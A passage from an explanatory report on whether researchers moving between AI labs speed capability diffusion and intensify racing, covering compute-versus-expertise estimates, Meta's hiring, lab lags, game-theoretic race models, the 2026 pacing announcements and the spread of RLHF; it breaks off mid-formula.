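A lack of computing power slowed most developers down. Cottier estimates that a typical project of this kind spent 16 times as much on computing as on salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81 times. Data was cheap compared with computing. GPT-3 cost about $49 million in computing, including trial and error, and had a core team of 25. OPT-175B cost about $6 million and had a core team of 11, largely because chips had improved and its developers could use public tools and research.

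Expertise was the second obstacle, and Cottier estimated how far money could replace it. With a computing budget of about $2 million, replicating GPT-3 in 2022 would have taken talent and hardware that only the top three to seven labs had. With about $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failed attempts and less efficient training, and would have needed only about four people who averaged six months' experience training models with a billion parameters or more.

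On those estimates, the best people and the best hardware together saved about $8 million. That was enough to determine whether a university department made the attempt, but it was a small sum for Google.

DeepMind and Google's own AI labs already had the engineers, the data and the chips. According to Cottier, they hadn't realized how useful models like GPT-3 were or how predictably they improved with size. If OpenAI had not published its papers, Cottier thinks another developer would have needed about six months to discover either an equally capable model or the scaling laws behind it (90% interval 1 to 18 months). Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves with more data, parameters and computing power.

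This insight was worth months to a leading lab, but it fits in a sentence. Any employee who understood it could have taken it to a competitor without knowing how to debug anything, though nobody needed to because OpenAI published it.

Cottier studied four ways in which knowledge spread: open publication, replication, small improvements on earlier work, and independent discovery. Hiring was not one of them, so the case studies don't show how many months a recruit saved a lab. Recruits could account for some of the "expertise" that some teams had and others lacked. At least one move may have mattered. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, left OpenAI for DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 then "did add an organizational push". Irving did not claim to have caused the early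 start. But because DeepMind had begun before the GPT-3 paper came out, the seven months from GPT-3 to Gopher are not a clean measure of how fast a lab can learn from a paper.

The findings suggest that a rich company with plenty of chips but few people who have trained large models should gain the most from hiring. A university with good people and no chips gains little, and so does a leading lab that already employs dozens of experts, unless the newcomer knows of a direction that the lab has overlooked.

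Publishing habits have changed since GPT-3. Cottier gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive, and DeepMind's later delays in publishing papers fit that forecast. When labs publish less, their rivals need to learn more from the people they hire, so hiring probably matters more now than it did then.

### What Meta's hires produced

In 2025 Meta had plenty of money and chips, and it spent heavily to hire AI researchers. Its last model before the hiring spree, Llama 4 Maverick, came out in April 2025 and scored 18 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark results. The new team's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, when the team was nine months old, and scored 52. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Life After Llama* notes that Muse Spark still fell short in coding and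 in agentic work, where a model carries out a multi-step task by itself.

Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives a similar result. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the index, on a scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Muse Spark scored 155 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158. The uncertainty range for Muse Spark's score is 151 to 164, so the two models may have been equally capable.

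Meta's competitors kept improving too. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) scored that model at 54 points and Claude Opus 5 at 61. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests by then, and the original Muse Spark scored only 43 on the new ones. Meta had therefore gained 11 points in four months but still trailed both Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which scored 57. Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, recruits from a largely separate pool of people.

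Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October 2026, fourteen months after the company says it began its "ground-up overhaul" (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) reports that the new models match or beat the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks Meta posted. So Meta needed about nine months to get close to the leaders and fourteen to reach the frontier.

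The best argument that the recruits had a large effect is that Meta was already rich and already had an AI division when Llama 4 disappointed, and its results improved after it brought in new people.

But Meta changed much else at the same time. It trained Muse Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It had also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data (Fortune, 2026). The deal brought in Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run the new unit. In October 2025 Meta cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division. The rise from 18 to 52 also overstates the progress, because Muse Spark was a reasoning model and Llama 4 Maverick was not. Meta's rivals had also moved to reasoning models.

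Meta had also been near the frontier before its hiring spree. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long after the first equally good proprietary model each leading open-weight model came out. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, a year before the spree, and it was 71 days behind. The recruits helped Meta regain a position it had recently held, which is easier than starting from nothing.

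Some of Meta's most prized recruits left within months, but the company still produced the models. The recruits may have already passed on what they knew, or no single one of them may have been essential. Either way, the departures suggest that the strength of the whole team mattered more than any one researcher. Meta's experience is good evidence that a company with money, chips and experienced staff can catch up in about a year, but we can't infer much from it about how much the staff contributed by themselves.

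### Reasoning models spread without a known hire

Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the kinds of steps that led to correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its R1 model the following January, 130 days behind o1-preview by Raschka's measure.

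No researcher is known to have taken the method from OpenAI to DeepSeek. DeepSeek had other ways to learn it. It had strong engineers, OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning was behind o1, and anyone could use the model and see that the idea worked. Training on a competitor's outputs may also have helped. DeepSeek then described its own method in a paper, so later developers had even less need to hire someone who knew it.

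If DeepSeek needed only 130 days after the launch of o1-preview without a recruit from OpenAI, a recruit who joined after the launch could have saved it at most 130 days. Someone who left OpenAI well before the launch might have saved it more, because OpenAI's staff knew before outsiders that the method worked. A researcher's knowledge of a secret method therefore probably loses much of its value when the product launches.

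R1 shows that a major new technique can spread between labs without a person carrying it. This one success doesn't show that hiring is generally unnecessary, because R1 came from an unusually capable team, and any labs that tried to build a reasoning model from public information and failed had no reason to announce it.

### How quickly new labs reached the frontier

If know-how were the main constraint, the new labs with the most experienced founders should have caught up fastest. Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3, and few new companies have started with more relevant experience. But Anthropic's releases didn't catch up with OpenAI's until 2024, three years after its founding, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on the ECI and GPT-4o scored 129. Anthropic may have had competitive models earlier, since a lab can finish a model before it chooses to sell it.

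xAI took about two years. Its Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 147.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.7. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing that went into Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than seven times its equally speculative estimate for GPT-5, which scored 150 a month later. It is also about fifteen times the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. xAI had recruited from several labs, but it also had an enormous number of chips.

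By one standard, Mistral moved even faster. In February 2024, less than a year after it was founded, it released Mistral Large, which it ranked second only to GPT-4 among models available to developers through an API. GPT-4 was almost a year old by then. Mistral had far less computing power than xAI, and it did not stay near the top. In December 2026, the leading open-weight models came from Moonshot AI and Amazon.

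These labs are hard to compare because they started at different times. Anthropic started when few investors believed in large language models, while xAI and Mistral started after ChatGPT, when investors were eager and more of the method was public. Three labs are also too few to separate the effect of experience from that of money. Still, the order in which they arrived doesn't match the experience of their founders. It seems that a few experienced people can quickly bring a new lab close to the frontier, but that the lab needs a lot of computing power to stay there.

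DeepSeek's V3.2 model, however, came within a point of Grok 4's score in December 2025, five months after Grok 4's release, with less than a hundredth of the estimated computing. Better methods can therefore replace a vast amount of hardware once another lab has reached the same level. The people who know those methods may be worth more than Cottier's $8 million figure implies, because training runs now cost so much more than GPT-3's did. If a recruit's advice makes a billion-dollar run 5% more efficient, it saves $50 million.

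### How far apart are the labs now?

Small savings of time matter more when labs are close together, and at the end of 2026 the leaders are very close. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the ECI on 9 November, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's newer model had joined it at the top within days. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

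How many months an ECI point represents depends on how fast scores are rising. The best score has risen by about 15 points in less than seven months, from GPT-5.5 Pro's 159 in April. At that pace, Google's eight-point gap equals three to four months of progress. Differences of one or two points mean little. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, even though both scored 169, but a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166.

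Open-weight models are not far behind either, although the answer depends on the test:

| Comparison | How far open-weight models lag |
|---|---|
| Average on the ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one, on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The first figure comes from Epoch AI, the next two from Raschka, who used an index by Artificial Analysis, and the last from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The true gap may be wider. Epoch AI points to some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. When its staff gave models tasks from their own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks.

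These lags limit how much a hire can affect the spread of dangerous abilities. Epoch AI recently had GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, break into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from published security fixes that users had not yet received. Someone who wants that ability therefore doesn't need to recruit a researcher from Anthropic. If open-weight models gain an ability about six months after the frontier regardless of the hire, then helping one more company reach it two months sooner changes the risk from outsiders only during those two months.

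The leading labs, though, compete over the ability to build the next model, which is different from being able to download an existing one. When only three or four months separate first place from third, a recruit who saves a lab six weeks can remove much of the leader's margin. So a hire might matter a lot in a race between the top labs even if it has little effect on general access to a capability.

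### What happens when AI does the research?

All these cases come from a time when people did most of the research. AI systems now do a growing share of it, which could make individual know-how either more or less valuable.

Automation should make practical skills less valuable first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six AI models did on 11 tasks of the kind that Epoch AI's staff regularly do. Each model got one attempt per task and about as much background as a new employee would. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Frontier models were good at coding and data analysis but weaker at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. A few weeks later, Hong found that the successors to the top two, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also did not meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

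Claude Opus 5.5 probably did better in Jaffe and Sherburn's test because their problems gave quick feedback, while Epoch AI's tasks were more open-ended. Writing and debugging training code also gives quick feedback, so AI is likely to make a new hire's experience with it less valuable soon. Large, slow and expensive projects give little feedback until the money is spent, so experience in choosing between them will probably keep its value for longer.

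For now, that judgement may become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work. Suppose a senior researcher's advice makes each experiment 10% more useful. On a team of five people, that advice adds the equivalent of half a person. If the researcher directs AI agents that do the work of 200 people, it adds the equivalent of 20. This would explain why labs pay a few individuals so much while trying to automate their jobs, a combination Axios also notes. Limited computing power reduces the effect, because agents that propose more experiments still have to share the same chips, but it also makes choosing the right experiments more valuable.

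The advantage should last only until models can make such choices as well as the best people. After that, the model and the chips that run it multiply research output, and a departing employee can't take either. Founders would lose more than people who move between labs. Someone who goes from Google to OpenAI swaps one lab's unreleased models for another's, while someone who founds a spin-off lab has only the models that anyone can buy or download.

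Automation also changes where a lab's knowledge is stored. When people run experiments, much of what they learn from the failures stays in their heads. AI agents leave code, logs and notes that other agents can search. More of the lab's tacit knowledge is then written down, and a researcher who leaves may never have read most of it. A competitor would gain less by hiring that researcher and more by stealing the files.

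## Do more and closer rivals make developers less careful?

Researchers who switch labs help keep the leading labs close together. *thoughts on ai 2027*, a LessWrong essay, calls this a slipstream effect and says that non-disclosure agreements "only work so well". If a lab takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, such moves could raise catastrophic risk even if they give no lab a new ability. No one can run a controlled experiment on the AI industry, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of races, along with an experiment on paid volunteers and what the labs did in the autumn of 2026.

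### A race in which precautions cost speed

Many later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses its level of precaution, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

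A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity toward its rivals. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by *d*. If the leader takes precautions *s*, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly less than *s* − *d*, and its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking gains it nothing as long as

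*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, or in other words *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its precautions, *s*, to its lead divided by the enmity, *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This agrees with the paper's result. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes precautions of 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%.

The average lead is *m*/(*n* + 1), because *n* random points divide the range from 0 to *m* into *n* + 1 pieces of equal average length. When *e* = 1 and *m* is no greater than 1, the average risk is therefore 1 − *m*/(*n* + 1). At *m* = 1, that is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the range to *m* = 0.5 also gives two teams a risk of 83%, so in this model it raises the risk as much as adding three more teams.

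Armstrong and colleagues interpret a low *m* as describing a technology in which skill matters little compared with cutting corners. But a low *m* also means that the teams' capabilities differ less, as happens when know-how spreads.

The results change when capabilities are hidden. If no team knows even its own capability, all of them choose the same precautions. Cutting these by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*m*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *es* to it. The cut also adds a danger of *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *m*/(*en*). If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it takes precautions of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. The paper's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

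| Teams | *m* | *e* | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row. More teams mean more danger, except in the last two rows when each team knows only its own capability. Capability matters a lot in those rows, and five teams are safer than two because the winner is reckless only if every team is weak, which is less likely with five.

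In 2013 the paper could plausibly describe real teams as ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs now compare their products on public benchmarks, so they are much closer to the last column. A lab moves closer still when it hires someone who has seen a rival's unreleased model.

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the top two teams affects the leader's precautions, so a hire that lifts the fifth-best lab to fourth has no effect. A hire by the leader lowers the risk by widening its lead. A hire raises the risk if it brings the runner-up closer or turns a more distant lab into a close runner-up. Founding a lab adds a team, and each extra team matters less than the one before. At *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, a third team raises the average risk from 67% to 75%, while a sixth raises it from 83% to 86%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that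 the most useful way to change the number of teams was to merge them, and that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations.

All of these percentages depend on the model's assumptions that each unit of precaution reduces capability by exactly one unit, that there is a single prize, and that the teams can't negotiate. The model is useful for judging the direction of each effect, but 83% is not an estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic.

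### Can safety knowledge make up for a smaller lead?

Researchers also carry safety knowledge, which the 2013 model leaves out. The following unpublished extension adds it as an illustration. Suppose all teams share methods that remove a fraction *k* of the danger that remains after their precautions. The probability of disaster is then (1 − *k*)(1 − *s*).

At *e* = 1, the leader's precautions don't change, and a modest improvement in shared safety methods (*k* = 0.2) is enough to bring the risk from 83% back down to 67%. This offsets the effect of either the three extra teams or the halved range.

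At lower enmity the answer is less comfortable. The runner-up now succeeds with probability *k* + (1 − *k*)(*s* − *d*) if it overtakes, and gets (1 − *e*)(*k* + (1 − *k*)*s*) if it doesn't. It stays behind as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e* − *k*/(1 − *k*). The leader can also always afford *s* = *d*, since the runner-up can't take fewer than zero precautions, so it chooses whichever of the two is larger. With *e* = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2:

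| Shared safety knowledge, *k* | Leader's precautions, *s* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 0.17 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 60% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 56% |

A little safety knowledge makes things worse here. It makes victory more likely to end well, so the runner-up has more to gain from winning and loses less by dropping precautions. The leader must then drop some too to stay ahead. This risk compensation outweighs the benefit of the knowledge until *k* passes 0.25. By then the runner-up has no precautions left to drop, so further knowledge only helps. At *e* = 1 the compensation never appears because the runner-up takes no precautions to begin with.

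The effect also depends on who learns the method. If a safety researcher brings *k* = 0.1 to the runner-up and the leader gains nothing, the same calculation gives a risk of 80%, compared with 60% before the move. Winning is now more attractive to the runner-up, and the leader has to cut its precautions to 0.2 without any new protection. In this model, a safety method is therefore worth less when a recruit takes it to one competitor than when everybody can read it. Real labs may be less calculating, but the example shows how overall risk can rise even when the runner-up has a safer method.

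A much more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also produces risk compensation, though a milder form. The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A lab that reaches that later point early has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

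Gan's baseline assumes that racing labs use half their computing for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, and adjusts the strength of the competition until the labs choose to use half their computing this way.

In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs didn't speed up. But they do speed up, devoting 61% of their computing to capability research, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. If these figures are right, safety knowledge is still well worth spreading. However, the model uses no data on how labs have responded to a real safety method, so the proportion cancelled could easily be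 wrong.

### An extra lab or a stronger one?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, founding a lab and strengthening an existing one have different effects. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote more of it to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

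A spin-off lab divides the existing talent, because some of its staff come from the limited number of people who have trained frontier models. Its funding often doesn't come from a fixed pool, since its investors might never have given the same sum to the old lab. A spin-off may therefore increase total resources.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on how many firms there are. The effect reverses at a critical number of firms, below which they expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they expect to lose but race anyway. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few competitors, richer firms may spend more on safety as well as on capability. Know-how that makes a lagging firm more productive is a resource of this kind, although it goes to one firm rather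 than to all of them. The same hire could therefore reduce the danger when there are few firms and increase it when there are many.

Firms can have a reason to race even when they expect to lose from it. Dziuda told UChicago News that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". A founder can use the same reasoning to justify one more lab, and it may even be correct for that founder while making things worse for everyone.

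Gan's calculations suggest that adding a lab raises the risk most when there are few labs. Two racing labs use 11% of their computing for capability research, and the risk is 53%. With three labs, the share of computing rises to 50% and the risk to 75%. With four or five, the share is 95% and the risk is 81%. These results assume that the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry as a whole is at a given speed. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount of danger, labs may hurry less once there are more than three, but the total risk still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five.

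None of this shows that fewer labs would be better overall. Armstrong and colleagues, like Gan, measure only the risk of disaster, so they count a win without disaster as safe whatever the winner then does with its power. The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's 75%, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 but also to spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Those goals are compatible if something other than a shortage of rivals slows development.

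### When a close rival makes a pause possible

Firms in the models so far choose once and stick to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, and each can see the other's progress. Safety improves at a steady rate, *g*, slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what current safety methods can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

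Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In one, both firms always race. In the other, which they call pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may slow down and let it catch up. Once the firms are level and within the safety limit, both advance only as fast as safety does.

Whether pacing or endless racing can last depends on how dangerous racing is. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which its profit shrinks with the rival's capability. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing cannot last, because each firm does better by racing. If the danger is above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing cannot last, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if the rival never does. Between the two values, either can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

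In the paper's numerical example, the leader is 0.1 ahead and at the safety limit. Racing at once is worth 0.345 times its current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival draws level and keeps racing, but 0.370, by the paper's formulas, if the rival also slows down once they are level. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it believes the rival will do after catching up.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger lead also makes waiting less attractive, because a leader that waits gives up its lead. By the same formulas, waiting for a cooperative rival beats endless racing only if the lead is smaller than about 0.29. A laggard that gains know-how could therefore make a pause easier to arrange, and the leader can be safe without a lead provided that its rival stops too. A larger lead has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, where the leader needs its lead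 to take precautions.

In this model, a recruit's safety knowledge makes pacing easier to sustain if it speeds up safety research, but harder if it makes racing itself less deadly. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant danger of 0.9 whenever the firms exceed the safety limit lies between them, so pacing is possible. A method that halves the danger to 0.45 takes it below the lower cutoff. Two firms that might have advanced together at no risk would now race, and with the danger constant at 0.45, disaster would eventually follow. This is an extreme case of risk compensation, and it depends on the firms caring only about profit.

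Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can race unnoticed for time *L*, it gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the labs could shorten that delay. Recruits may also shorten it to a small degree, since someone who left a competitor last month knows roughly how far it has got. In the 2013 model, such information usually increases the danger by showing the leader how little room it has for precautions. Here it reduces the danger, because a firm has less reason to cheat if it expects its rival to notice.

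Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. The three labs would slow to the pace they would have agreed on together, taking 69 months instead of 18, with a 6% risk instead of 75%. Hiring also spreads knowledge, but more slowly and less completely. A lab has less to gain by rushing if it expects its secrets to leak within weeks, but it keeps most of that incentive if the leak takes six months. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the published findings too.

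### What volunteers did in a race

The best-known experiment on this question found less than its title suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 volunteers recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more straight away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

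Whoever had gone further won 100 units of the experiment's currency, while a single round paid at most 2.4. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and neither came true. People did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The finding about falling behind comes from later exploratory analysis. In one version, when both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind had about 1.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe as a player who was level (*p* = 0.048). In another version, which left out the player's first-round choice, the effect was smaller and not statistically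 significant (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better. In both versions, when a player was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.002 and *p* = 0.001).

If the effect of falling behind is real, a hire that closes the gap should calm the laggard and worry the leader about equally, leaving little net change. The response to the rival's last move suggests that how a laggard uses its know-how matters more than how far behind it is. A newly strong rival that visibly skips safety tests might lead others to do the same, and a careful one might make others more careful.

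The experiment can't show that rivals make people careless, though, because every participant had exactly one rival. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. A lab therefore has less incentive to avoid one than the damage would justify.

### The pauses and limits of November 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. Employees had already petitioned for something similar.

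Anthropic then acted alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

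On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a different proposal, that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

Taken literally, the 2013 model does not fit Anthropic's behavior. In the model, a leader with almost no lead takes almost no precautions. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best AI models were roughly level that month, yet Anthropic delayed a training run when, according to Amodei, no incident had forced it to.

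However, the delay may have set Anthropic back very little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, probably in part because smaller-scale research continued. A lab in a fierce race could still accept losing three days, so the training delay is weak evidence against the race models. If a lab gave up months of progress while a rival carried on, that would be evidence that the models were badly wrong.

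The release pause looks more expensive, because Anthropic can't sell a model that it doesn't release. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, it also makes mutual restraint harder to sustain if development continues inside the company, because rivals find it harder to see how far Anthropic has got. Publishing internal measurements would help. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published some on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), using OpenAI's suggested metric of how well a model predicts text.

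OpenAI's plan is closer to pacing as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, since labs would advance only as their safeguards did. But it commits OpenAI to nothing until others agree, and it needs a measure that everyone trusts, because a lab that can game the measure can race in secret. Kaplan objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan estimates that if one of three labs cut its capability research to the level they would all have agreed on, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing. The industry would get 27% of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would bring. Anthropic's six-week delay is a far smaller step, and because the two announcements came on the same day, it is hard to tell whether either company was responding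 to the other. A better test of the prediction would be whether OpenAI or Google delays a training run of its own or uses Anthropic's delay to get ahead.

### Would similar labs find it easier to cooperate?

One reply to the more pessimistic models is that the spread of researchers makes labs more alike, and similar labs may coordinate more easily. Their staff use the same methods, so they can agree on what a dangerous capability is and how to test for it. Someone who has worked at two labs can judge whether one is exaggerating its precautions to the other. And when two labs are equally advanced, neither gives up a lead by stopping development.

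*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology, where each advance risks disaster. In the model, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm has little confidence that the other is rational, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if that confidence is high.

Moving between labs might build such confidence, since former colleagues know how people at the other lab think. But a spin-off can begin with a loss of trust, as Anthropic did, leaving two companies with very similar skills whose leaders have fallen out. Labs that become similar through ordinary job changes may therefore cooperate more readily than labs that are similar because one split from the other.

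Labs can also lower the stakes of losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise by the winner to give away part of an enormous profit. Suppose the winner pledges half, and each team thinks the donation would be 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then reduces an enmity of 0.5 to about 0.31. With a lead of 0.2, the risk falls from 60% to 36%, with no change in what each team knows. If working together makes researchers less hostile to a rival lab's success, and they have some say in what their own lab does, their moves between labs would also reduce enmity.

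Not every model finds that similar developers are more careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated races among 100 or more developers. When every developer had the same number of competitors, unsafe development was about as common as when all of them competed with each other. It became much rarer when a few developers had many competitors and most had few. This is only a partial counterexample, because the simulation varied how many rivals each developer had, not how alike their staff or methods were. The few frontier labs also nearly all compete with one another, unlike the developers in the safer simulated races.

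The clearest real case of coordination so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. As Gan describes it, each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

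So the labs could agree on what careful development involves, but not on going slower. Shared methods and former colleagues should help most with the first kind of agreement. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't change the incentive to race. If audits led every lab to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. The accord may still be a first step towards such a rule, because companies that already audit their models and meet to discuss standards have some of what they would need to check compliance.

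All six signatories are American, and Moonshot AI, the closest Chinese competitor, did not sign. Researchers who move between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can do little to build trust with Moonshot, which mostly hires people from outside that group.

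## What did the spread of RLHF do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-documented safety technique that moved between labs with its developers. It also helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted, so the researchers who spread it may have made AI safer, sped up the race, or both.

### How RLHF works

After its main training, a language model only continues text. If someone types a question, the model may continue with more questions, because the internet contains many lists of questions. Developers then use supervised training to teach it to imitate answers that people have written, usually followed by RLHF.

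Developers begin by collecting comparisons. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue. The model writes two answers, and a paid rater picks the better one. Picking the better answer is much quicker than writing a good one.

The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives every answer a score. If A scores *a* and B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

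1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)),

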